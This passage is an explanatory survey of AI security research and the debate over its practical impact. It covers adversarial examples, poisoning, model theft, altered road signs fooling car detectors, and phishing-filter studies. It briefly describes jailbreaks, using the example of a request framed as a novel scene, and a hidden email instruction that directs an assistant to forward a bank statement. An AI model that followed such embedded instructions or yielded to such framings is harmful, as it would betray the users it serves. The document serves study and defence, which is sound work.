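# Doubts about the real impact of AI security risks, and the efforts to answer them in industry and academia

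## AI security and the doubts about it

AI security means protecting AI systems from people who try to make them fail, leak information or misbehave. Since about 2025 the term has also covered protecting others from AI systems that people use as weapons or that carry out attacks on their own. The older sense comes from adversarial machine learning, a research field that studies attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them.

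In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terms and attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) put the literature on AI security at more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. Yet for most of the field's history, engineers, security staff and some well-known researchers have doubted that its findings matter outside the laboratory, and some of their reasons were good. To follow their argument, readers need some knowledge of what the attacks are, what they assume about the attacker, and how a person builds one.

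Adversarial machine learning covers attacks that exploit the way a model learns from data. Stealing the password to the server where a model runs is ordinary hacking, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to the existing cybersecurity manuals. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) traces the weakness to developers' traditional assumption that the inputs a model receives in use will statistically resemble those it received in training. This assumption is useful for building accurate models, but it overlooks attackers who choose inputs because the model gets them wrong.

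### Five kinds of attack

Evasion means getting a harmful input past a model that is already in use. Biggio (2025), in the keynote *Wild Patterns*, illustrates this with a toy spam filter that gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. "Start" counts +2, while "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" count +1 each. "Campus", which suggests honest mail, counts −4. A stock tip containing the first five words scores +6, and the filter marks anything above zero as spam. If the spammer writes "St4rt" and "b4ng", which the filter doesn't recognize, the score drops to +3. Adding "campus" at the end lowers it to −1, so the message reaches the inbox and is still readable. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered in this way, often only slightly, so that a model gets it wrong.

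Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Spam filters are again the everyday example, because they learn from incoming mail and anyone can send mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. A more targeted version stopped victims from receiving particular emails.

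Model theft, called model extraction in the technical literature, means working out a model's details or building a working copy from its answers to queries. Suppose a company charges a small fee each time its model estimates the price of a used car. A competitor could submit descriptions of many thousands of cars, record the prices, and train its own model on them.

The last two kinds apply to chatbots and the products that companies build on them. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model gives an answer its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot that declines to explain how to pick a neighbour's lock might explain it when the user asks for a burglary scene in a novel. In a prompt injection, the instructions are in material that the model reads. If an assistant summarises a person's email, for instance, a message might contain an order, in white letters on a white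 background, to forward the latest bank statement to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the problem to combining text from the application's designer with text from an unvetted source in a single prompt. (They also use the term for instructions that the user types.) The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim of a hidden instruction.

Jailbreaks also involve both senses of AI security. Once developers began adding safeguards against harmful uses, those safeguards became targets, and a person who breaks them may want the model's help against someone else.

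### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

How worrying an attack is depends on who could carry it out. Researchers set this out in a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, sorts attackers' goals into three kinds. An integrity violation gets something past the system while it otherwise works normally, as when a spammer evades a filter. An availability violation disrupts the system for its legitimate users, as in the SpamBayes attack. The third goal is to obtain private information about the model, its data or its users. Attackers may know some or all of the training data, the features (the measurements of each input that the model uses), the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters (the numbers set by training). Their capabilities depend on whether they can alter the training data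 or only the inputs, and on which changes leave the attack worth making. For example, a malware author can add code that never runs, but can't delete the code that does the damage.

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and defend white-box attacks as a test against the worst possible adversary. A white-box result therefore suggests how severe an attack could be, but not how often such attackers will appear in practice.

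Biggio and Roli add that a black-box attacker still needs some knowledge of the system, although the label can suggest otherwise. The attacker always knows roughly what the system is for, and must also know roughly what it measures. For example, if a malware detector watches what a program does when it runs, adding code that never runs will change nothing, and an attacker who doesn't know this will fail however many queries he sends.

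### How a gradient attack works

Most of the image-model attacks that made the field famous use the same mathematics as training. During training, a program computes a loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. The program uses this gradient to adjust the parameters slightly and reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the *input*, and adjusts the input slightly to increase the loss.

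Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to one step, which they named the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the original input (for a picture, a list of pixel values), y is its correct label, and θ is the model's parameters. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one number per pixel, and the sign function replaces each number with +1, −1 or 0, depending on whether it is positive, negative or zero. So each pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the model's error.

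Why should such small moves matter? The simplest case is a linear model, which, like the toy spam filter, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Take one with 1,000 features, whose weights have an average size of 0.5, some positive and some negative. The attacker wants a higher score, so he moves each feature by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign. A feature with a positive weight goes up, a feature with a negative weight goes down, and both moves push the score the same way. Each contributes 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 on average, and the total is

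$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 5$$

An input that scored −3, on the safe side of a threshold at zero, now scores +2, though no feature has changed by more than 0.01. In general, the score shifts by ε·m·n, where ε is the size of the change to each feature, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of features. With 100,000 features, the same invisible change would shift the score by 500. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because the changes mostly cancel out. If every weight is 0.5 in size, moving each of the 1,000 features up or down by 0.01 at random typically shifts the score by about 0.16.

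The recipe also works on deep networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda by an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and an image network labelled it a gibbon. On a standard set of handwritten digits they used a much larger ε of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits legible. One neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Also training the network on such examples reduced the error to 17.9%, though its confidence in wrong answers stayed high.

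Their explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, has held up less well than their method. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and found networks less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The subject is still open, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also begins with a panda and a list of attacks, defences and attempted explanations from the past decade.

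Computing the gradient in the formula requires white-box access to the model's parameters, but an attacker without that access can use the gradient of a substitute model instead. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes this method. The attacker sends the target a set of chosen inputs, records the labels it returns, and trains the substitute on those inputs and labels. He then builds adversarial examples against the substitute and sends them to the target, which very often misclassifies them too. The same method defeats defences that merely hide the gradient.

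### From spam filters to image networks

Many accounts date the field from the work on image networks that became widely known in 2014. Biggio disputes this in a slide titled "ML Security Did Not Start in 2014!" He has an interest in the claim because he wrote some of the earlier work, but the dates support it.

Spam filters were the first target. By 2004, spammers were inserting innocent words into their messages and breaking up incriminating ones with stray punctuation, and they found new tricks each time the filters were fixed. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled this as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter is penalized for its mistakes. The spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with each change, since a message too garbled to sell anything is worthless to him. They worked out which changes would get a given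 message past a standard filter with the least loss to the spammer, and then designed a filter that expects those changes. They assumed that each player knows the other's gains and losses and that the spammer knows the filter, but conceded that real players were unlikely to know so much.

Spammers and defenders kept adapting to each other while the theory developed. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers began in 2005 to put their text inside images, where word filters could not read it. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from pictures, and spammers then covered the pictures with random noise. In 2006, other researchers asked more broadly whether machine learning was suitable at all where someone has a reason to cheat it, and drew up a first classification of the attacks.

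In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a classifier that was then very common, the support vector machine, which separates two classes of data with a boundary. They used gradients to find the most damaging single example to add to the training data. Their models learned to tell one handwritten digit from another, such as a 7 from a 1. In the runs they showed, one added example raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The training sets held only 100 digits, so one example was a larger share than it would be in a commercial system. The attacker also had to know the training data, which they called "generally, an unrealistic assumption", but they suggested that a real attacker could use similar data instead.

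Even specialists could easily mistake an attack's weakness for a model's strength. According to Biggio, Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that the most aggressive evasion they could devise got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, against 50% for a linear one. They attributed the difference to nonlinearity. That same year, Biggio and his co-authors published a gradient attack that worked on nonlinear models, and in 2014 Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

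In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reached the same finding in deep learning while studying how networks represent images. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a label they chose, and got a leading image network to label a series of ordinary photographs as ostriches. They named these altered images adversarial examples. For every network and every sample they tried, they found one that a person could hardly tell from the original. Random noise was less effective. Networks still classified digits correctly about half the time when noise made them nearly unreadable to people, but never classified the carefully altered digits correctly.

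The altered digits also caused errors in other networks, including ones trained on different data, which is why the substitute-model attack works. But in one set of tests by Szegedy and colleagues, a model's error rate on digits altered to fool another model ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

### The five doubts

Doubts about the practical impact of AI security research also came from within the field. Biggio describes two decades of its work as "toy problems with clear mathematical formulation" and recalls that the attacks seemed an academic matter at first. Others thought that companies simply didn't know about the risks. Polyakov and Neelou (2021) presented *The History of Adversarial AI*, a security conference talk that drew on almost 2,000 papers, and said the goal of their research was to make companies aware.

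Five doubts recur, against very different attacks and often several at once:

1. The attack fails outside the laboratory. Changing the pixels in a file is easier than fooling a moving camera, and the machine around the model may catch the mistake, as a car with a map of known stop signs might.
2. Attackers have cheaper ways to get what they want. A criminal with a stolen password or a convincing phone call has no need to compute a gradient.
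3. The attacks have harmed nobody. After thousands of papers, the doubter asks for a victim, a loss or a court case, and treats the lack of one as evidence.
4. The harm adds little to what people can already do. This is a claim about marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what people could manage without it: if a search engine already turns up the dangerous instructions, a chatbot that repeats them has changed little.
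5. Ordinary security, or someone else, will deal with it. Access controls and monitoring will stop the attacker before he reaches the model, or else the problem belongs to the model's vendor, the cloud provider or the security team down the hall.

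## Altered road signs and self-driving cars

A dispute began in 2017 over whether an attacker could alter a road sign so that people would still read it correctly but a self-driving car would not. Stop signs are the usual example because they stand unguarded in public, altering one requires no access to the car's computer, and a car that misses one may kill someone.

In 2016 Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial examples, photographed them with a phone, and found that a network still got many of them wrong. But they took each photograph from close up, while a car's camera views a sign from a constantly changing distance and angle.

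### "NO need to worry"

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that the car's own movement would defeat the attack. They expected an altered sign to fool the car from only a few positions, so the car could still read the sign correctly by taking a running majority vote over its video frames.

To test this, they photographed stop signs from a car and used 100 of the pictures to attack YOLO, a freely available object detector that draws boxes around objects in a picture and labels them. They made three altered versions of each sign. One used the fast gradient sign method, another repeated that method in many smaller steps, and the third used Szegedy and colleagues' search for a minimal change. They allowed unusually large changes, up to 51 on the usual 0–255 scale of pixel values, so that nobody could blame the results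 on a weak attack. Then they printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. Because the printed signs were much smaller than real stop signs, they took these distances to represent a few metres on the road.

Their main measure was the destruction rate, which they took from Kurakin's work. The experimenter selects image files of signs that the detector recognizes before they are altered but gets wrong afterward, then prints the altered versions and photographs the prints. The destruction rate is the share of these signs that the detector recognizes in the photographs, so a high rate is bad for the attacker. If 50 altered files fool the detector and it recognizes 41 of them once they are printed and photographed, the rate is 82%.

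| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | – | 28% | – |
| Fast gradient sign | 57% | 78% | 29% | 82% |
| Repeated small steps | 29% | 32% | 27% | 86% |
| Search for a minimal change | 34% | 51% | 33% | 93% |

At 1.5 m, between 82% and 93% of the attacks stopped working. (This rate excludes signs that the detector missed before anyone altered them, so it can reach 93% even when the detector finds only a third of the signs.) The weakness of the experiment is that YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 m, as the first row shows. It found the altered signs at least as often, but a detector that misses nearly three stop signs in four is a poor stand-in for the one in a car. At 0.5 m, where YOLO worked better, the repeated-step attack cut detection from 65% to 29%.

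Greater distance didn't always weaken the attack, either. Lu and colleagues made a second set of patterns using a sign classifier instead of YOLO, and these were coarser. Patterns made with the fast gradient sign method reduced recognition at 1.5 m to 7%, compared with 30% for unaltered signs, but had much less effect at 0.5 m. They concluded that a pattern works best at a particular distance, which need not be the nearest.

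Their road test is better evidence for their case. They printed three signs and their altered versions, fixed the prints one at a time to a real stop sign, and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windshield. The prints were smaller and blurrier than a real sign, so the detector had to be closer to pick up any of them, altered or not. It rarely got an altered sign wrong. On one approach it labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in all the others. They admitted that their attack wasted effort on irrelevant parts of the detector's output, which may have made the patterns weak. They also wrote that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact" if no one could build a pattern that works from most viewpoints.

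Other specialists interpreted the same results differently. Goodfellow, by then at Google, told the news site Quartz that "the adversarial examples do clearly interfere" with the detector, and the results at 0.5 m support his view. Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University, who had often worked with Goodfellow, agreed and added that a more sophisticated attacker would probably design the pattern to work from different angles.

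### One pattern for many views

OpenAI did so within five days. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, first confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. He altered a photograph of a cat until a network labelled it a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the right label. He then made images that kept fooling the network when they were enlarged, shrunk, rotated or shifted.

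Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, gave the method, which they called expectation over transformations. An ordinary attack looks for a small change that makes the wrong label likely in one fixed picture. Theirs looks for a change that makes it likely on average over many versions of the picture:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

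Here x is the original picture, x′ the altered one, and ŷ the wrong label the attacker wants. T is the range of transformations the picture may undergo, such as zooming or rotation, and t is one of them, drawn at random. The condition on the right keeps every pixel within ε of its original value.

In practice, a program draws a batch of random transformations, applies each to the current picture, and computes the gradient for each result. It averages the gradients, moves the pixels a little in the direction of the average, and repeats with a new batch. If a change to the pixels makes "oil filter" more likely at normal size but equally less likely at triple size, the two effects cancel in the average and the program doesn't make the change. Changes that help from most viewpoints build up.

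Athalye and Sutskever tried to make a network classify the cat image as an oil filter at every zoom level from 1 to 5. An ordinary attack worked only at the original size. When they optimised for the five whole-number sizes together, the image worked at those sizes but failed between them. It worked throughout the range only when they optimised for sizes sampled at random from the whole range. They then added rotation, shifts, noise and changes of brightness, and the printed images still fooled the network through a phone camera held at various distances and angles.

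So changes of viewpoint alone don't protect a model, and Athalye had answered the Illinois paper's open question within the week. But his result didn't settle the whole dispute, because he attacked a classifier he had full knowledge of and didn't test a detector or a car. David Forsyth, the senior member of the Illinois group, was much more cautious than his paper's title. He told Quartz that the group had examined only whether the straightforward attacks of the time would work on self-driving cars, and that "the correct conclusion is 'more research is needed.'"

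### Stickers, classifiers and detectors

That summer Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues applied a similar idea to real signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. They photographed a stop sign from many distances and angles and in different light, then searched for one pattern that worked across all the photographs. They confined the changes to chosen parts of the sign, so that the result could pass for graffiti or stickers, and penalized colours that a printer can't reproduce. According to the abstract, a model mistook the stop sign for a speed limit sign in 100% of the test conditions. Schneier (2017) shared the abstract on his security blog in *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs*.

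Some of those readers were unimpressed. One proposed a more accurate headline: "Researchers find a way to fool a classifier that they themselves built". Another, who drove a Tesla, wrote that his dashboard had shown the right speed limit even though ice had made the sign unreadable. He took this as proof that the car stores the locations of signs and doesn't depend on detecting them.

In October 2017 the Illinois group made the first complaint in detail. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker group's own photographs and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The researchers gave no counts for this result because they considered the effects "so strong that there is no point in significance testing".

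Lu and colleagues based their explanation on the difference between a classifier and a detector. A classifier names the sign in a picture that is mostly road sign, while a detector must first find the sign in a whole street scene. Evtimov and colleagues had cropped each sign out of its video frame, shrunk it to 32 by 32 pixels, and given it to a classifier. If the crop fits the sign closely, distant and near signs end up almost the same size, which removes most of the difficulty of a moving camera. A detector's boxes are rarely so exact. The sign's position within the box shifts from frame to frame, so the pattern on the sign has to work despite these shifts as well as changes in distance and angle. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical sign, not that detectors were immune.

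This stopped being true before the end of the year, when three of the four Illinois researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. It is the earliest entry in a list of successful physical attacks on sign recognition that Wang, Xie and colleagues compiled in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024).

The sticker group then produced its own attack on a detector in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). The target, YOLO v2, divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, 1,805 in all. Each box has a probability for every kind of object the detector can recognize. To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to push the probability of "stop sign" below the detection threshold in all of the boxes. The program therefore repeatedly finds the box where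 that probability is highest and alters the pattern on the sign to reduce it. At each step it also moves and rotates the sign at random within the scene, because early patterns had failed as soon as the sign changed position.

The researchers filmed each sign starting from 30 feet away and continuing until it passed out of view. Outdoors, YOLO v2 missed a stop sign covered by an altered poster in 156 of 215 frames (72.5%) and one with two rectangular stickers in 146 of 230 (63.5%). Indoors, both miss rates were about 85%. The researchers also ran the outdoor videos through Faster R-CNN, a detector the patterns were not designed to fool. It missed the sign with the poster in 40.2% of frames and the one with stickers in 18.9%.

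The Illinois group's proposed majority vote would therefore fail with YOLO v2 but work with Faster R-CNN. The result tables don't include an unaltered sign, so some of the misses may be ordinary errors, which YOLO had made often in the Illinois experiment. Eykholt and colleagues said they had tested only the detector, so it was still unknown whether the attack would get past the rest of a car's control system.

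### Why not just knock the sign down?

The next objection was that, even if the attack worked, it was unclear why anyone would use it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a vandal can cover a stop sign with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it over. They included a photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground and noted that this attack fools the model every time, in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Goodfellow, who had defended the importance of the altered signs to Quartz a year earlier, was a co-author.

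They concluded from such cases that if attackers have an easier way to reach their goal than making the model mislabel something, research on mislabelling may be missing what matters for that system's security. They mainly criticised the large literature on defences against tiny changes to an image. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make a change that nobody could notice, and found none. They also argued that carmakers have to deal with missing and misleading signs anyway. Wind blows stop signs over, some intersections lack the sign they should have, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs on them. A car that handles these situations safely should also cope with stickers on a sign.

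Readers of Schneier's blog had said much the same in 2017. One wrote that swapping road signs by hand would already cause far more mayhem. Another quoted a 1997 *Washington Post* report about three friends who stole road signs for decoration after a night of drinking. Soon afterwards, a truck hit a car that had driven through an intersection where a stop sign was missing, and three teenagers died.

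For an attacker who wants a crash at a particular intersection and doesn't care who is in it, the objection settles the matter.

A missing sign, like the one in the *Post* story, endangers every driver who comes along, and anyone who knows the road can see that something is wrong. A pattern that fools only machines better suits an attacker who wants to harm or discredit automated cars in particular. People who pass a stop sign with two stickers on it have little reason to call the city, and Gilmer and colleagues concede that a subtle attack is easier to deny and may go undetected for longer.

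That leaves a narrow use for altered signs, and none of the studies in this dispute describes a crime or a crash in which someone had altered a sign to fool a machine. Gilmer and colleagues could cite real spammers, malware authors and people who pirated pay-per-view boxing, but for road signs they could cite only ordinary vandalism.

### Tests on cars that people can buy

The automotive security unit of Harman International, which had a business interest in the subject, ran the first test on a commercial system. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) altered speed limit signs because most cars at the time could read no others. They knew nothing about the car's software, so they designed the changes to fool their own classifiers and hoped that some would also fool the car. They used only shades of grey, which look like wear or sun damage.

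The researchers expected fewer than 5% of the patterns to work on the car, and printing hundreds of full-size signs to find those few would have been expensive, so they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen. They photographed the screen from 7 to 15 m away and at various angles, and gave the photographs to a different classifier. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the usable views. The researchers chose by hand which of these to print, then drove past the printed signs on a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h.

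About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap. Some made the car report the wrong speed limit. Others unexpectedly froze its sign recognition for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues counted as a success. The 40% covers only signs that had already passed a severe selection, so it is a poor guide to an attacker's chances on a first attempt. The work involved supports Gilmer's point about effort, but an attacker has to do it only once, because anybody can reprint a working sign.

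A test of one unnamed car could not show how common the weakness was. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They posted their results in September 2024 and presented them at a security conference in February 2025. By agreement with the manufacturers, they named five models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but did not reveal which four they had tested. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and designed a version of each against each of two publicly available detectors. One car could read only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both. With five pairings of car and sign, three attacks and two detectors, there were 30 combinations, and they tried each three times.

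The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, it hid a stop sign from the same car every time. Those two were among 12 combinations with stop signs, and none of the 18 with speed limit signs worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for attacks on models they weren't designed for.

One of the successes was the sticker attack that had fooled Faster R-CNN in only 18.9% of outdoor frames. So at least one popular car was easier to fool than a standard academic model, which the sticker group's critics could not have predicted from their tests. But Wang and colleagues tested only narrow conditions, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when it should have, and Morgulis and colleagues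 also recorded only the recognition system's output. Neither group tested whether a car would drive through an intersection without stopping.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues investigated why attacks that did well on academic models did so badly on cars, and found a feature they named spatial memorization. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past. They showed this by holding a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute, and then driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically drops it within three seconds.

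A car with such a memory needs to see a real sign only once, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to succeed every time the car looks. Suppose that an altered stop sign escapes detection in 90% of frames and that the camera takes 20 frames on the approach, each independent of the others. The chance that the sign escapes in all 20 is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

or 12%. An attack that looks formidable frame by frame fails seven times out of eight.

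For a fake sign the same memory helps the attacker, since one false detection is enough. A poster that passes for a stop sign in only 10% of frames will fool the car at least once in 20 frames with a probability of

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{20} \approx 0.88$$

If an attack succeeds with probability x at each of m independent moments, hiding works with probability xᵐ and faking with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. Real frames are not independent, because the print and the light change little from one to the next. A pattern that fools the detector once will probably do so again, so hiding should work more often than the 12% for independent frames, and faking less often than the 88%. Wang and colleagues used fewer, longer moments, between two and five on a typical approach. With five moments and a 50% chance at each, hiding works 3% of the time and faking 97%.

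They applied the same reasoning to the published attacks. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues hid a stop sign from the detector it was designed for in an average of 56.8% of frames over the last 30 m. It worked almost perfectly beyond 20 m but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m, where a car that remembers the signs it has detected would catch it. The attack's estimated success rate over the whole approach was 6.6%. For the best of the three attacks, the rate fell from 87.1% of frames to 45.1% over the whole approach.

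Memory cannot fully explain why attacks failed on real cars. The one car that showed no evidence of memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the car on which two attacks succeeded did have it. The manufacturers' software is secret, so Wang and colleagues could only speculate about the other causes. They could rule out maps, because no map would include a sign that had just been put up on a parking roof.

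The estimates for fake signs are more worrying. Wang and colleagues tested a hiding attack and a faking attack, both published by one group in 2019, on six detectors that neither was designed for. Allowing for memory, hiding succeeded 12.4% of the time and faking 64.2%. The tests on the four cars covered only hidden signs, so these figures come from printed signs, academic detectors and the formulas above. A vandal could also put up a genuine stop sign, so Gilmer's objection applies here too. But a carmaker's defence against fake signs has to work on every camera image, whereas a defence against hiding has to work only once during the approach.

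## Spam, malware and phishing filters

Spammers, malware authors and phishers (people who build fake login pages to steal passwords) try every day to get past email and malware filters, many of which use machine learning. Researchers could therefore check whether these people use the attack methods studied in AI security research or easier ones.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) collected the most direct evidence in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Four of the six researchers worked in industry, at Meta, Norton and the start-up Robust Intelligence. In a talk about the paper, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) recalled that the idea came from a research seminar in Germany in July 2022. The seminar opened with a survey in which practitioners, asked about defending their models, had answered "Why do so?", and participants from industry kept remarking that "real attackers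 guess".

### Facebook's four layers

Papers on evading a spam filter usually imagine a single model that reads a post, allows or blocks it, and lets the sender see the result. Facebook's system has four layers, and a spammer has to get past all of them:

1. Automation: is a script or a bot doing this? The same check stops an attacker from sending the system thousands of test posts in a short time.
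2. Access: did the account get its permission to post honestly? Most abuse comes from fake or stolen accounts.
3. Activity: does the account behave like an ordinary user's? Hardly anyone buys counterfeit sunglasses, so a spammer has to post in bulk to earn anything.
4. Application: does the post itself contain something forbidden, such as nudity or hate speech? This layer contains the deep-learning classifiers that researchers usually attack.

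Spammers who fail don't learn which layer caught them. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, demand a CAPTCHA or delay its response, and it may react differently to the same post on another day. This seriously hinders the black-box attacks in the literature, which use the model's responses to improve an input step by step.

Apruzzese and colleagues concede that a patient spammer who posts little and imitates ordinary users is harder to catch, but they expect few such spammers because each post earns so little. They give no figures for how often each layer works, so readers cannot check how strong the defence is overall.

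More layers can also give a system more places to fail. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues attacked machine-learning products with millions of users, with full access to the software. They often found the weakness in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model fails to reject an invalid input, for example, the next receives data it was never meant to handle. Even with this access, they seldom succeeded on the first attempt, and they recommended that a system stop answering a user who sends several bad inputs. They also judged unsophisticated attacks more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against.

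### What phishers do

Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the logs of a security company's phishing detector to see what attackers were trying. The detector scores each web page using several image classifiers, which look for things like a familiar logo or a login form. The company's analysts look only at pages with uncertain scores.

In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages. Among those that imitated the 40 most popular targets, it marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through the screenshots looking for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after 4,600 pages. The other 4,500 pages they reviewed were merely unlike anything in the training data, often because a company had a new logo or a changing background.

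The 100 candidate pages used old tricks, and some combined several. Phishers had restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo or another part of the page on 20, and left out the company's name on 16. On others, they had stretched the logo, put a pattern behind it or misspelled "password". Phishers have used such tricks for decades to confuse software that reads text from images, and none of these pages showed signs of gradient-based methods.

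However, the researchers can't tell from a blurred logo how the phisher arrived at it, and they admit that only the phisher could say for certain. In the talk, they asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." The study would also have missed any page that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would have confidently scored it as harmless and no analyst would have seen it. The study is therefore good evidence about attacks that partly worked, but much weaker evidence about the most successful ones.

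Their other search had a similar weakness. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public list of AI failures with over 1,600 reports at the time, and got 2 results for "evasion" and 6 for "adversarial machine learning". Those eight results at most are hard to reconcile with a 2020 prediction by the research firm Gartner that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. But a keyword search misses reports that use other words, and a company may never learn that someone evaded its filter, or may prefer not to announce it.

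### Why query counts mislead

Researchers often judge how hard a black-box attack is by the number of queries it needs. A 2021 contest showed that this number can be a poor measure of the work involved. The organizers gave contestants ten phishing pages and access to seven detectors, each of which returned the probability that a page was phishing. Contestants had to alter the code of each page so that it looked the same in a browser but scored below 0.1 on every detector. Four teams managed this for all 70 pairs of page and detector, and the organizers ranked them by how few queries they had made.

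| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (two people) | 320 | day 31 | day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | day 31 | day 41 |
| 3rd (one person) | 608 | day 5 | day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | day 17 | day 42 |

The winning attack used about half as many queries as the third-placed one and 3% as many as the fourth, but it took more working time than the third. The two winners took 42 days, or up to 84 person-days, while the person in third place needed at most 12 person-days. The true gap is probably smaller than sevenfold, because the winners said they had waited to see what others would do. The fourth-placed team made by far the most queries, but a program apparently made them, so the team may have done less work by hand than anyone else.

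The winners first considered copying the detectors with a great many queries, but gave up the idea because of the scoring. A criminal isn't bound by that scoring. He can easily make 10,000 queries if nobody is watching, but will find it very hard if Facebook's first layer blocks him after the first hundred. The difficulty depends on the defender, so a query count means little without a description of the system around the model.

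The top three teams relied on their knowledge of how web pages work. Similarly, the winning attackers in a 2020 malware contest hid each malicious program inside another program. All 50 of their samples got past every detector, including the winning defender's, which stopped 77% of all the malware submitted.

Few academic papers on attacks against machine learning dealt with spam, malware or phishing filters. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on such attacks, or defences against them, that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning, although many companies use simpler models for data stored in tables. Images were the test data in 63% of the papers, while malware, phishing and network intrusion together made up 5%. Only 20% included an experiment on a real system. Three papers gave the cost of an attack in money,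 and none counted anyone's working time.

### The economic argument

On July 22, 2022, Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI team at the security company Sophos, explained on Twitter why adversarial examples were not his team's first priority. Biggio, whose early attacks on spam and malware filters helped found the field, replied that adversarial examples could still reveal blind spots in a complex system. Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, then argued against prioritizing them on economic grounds.

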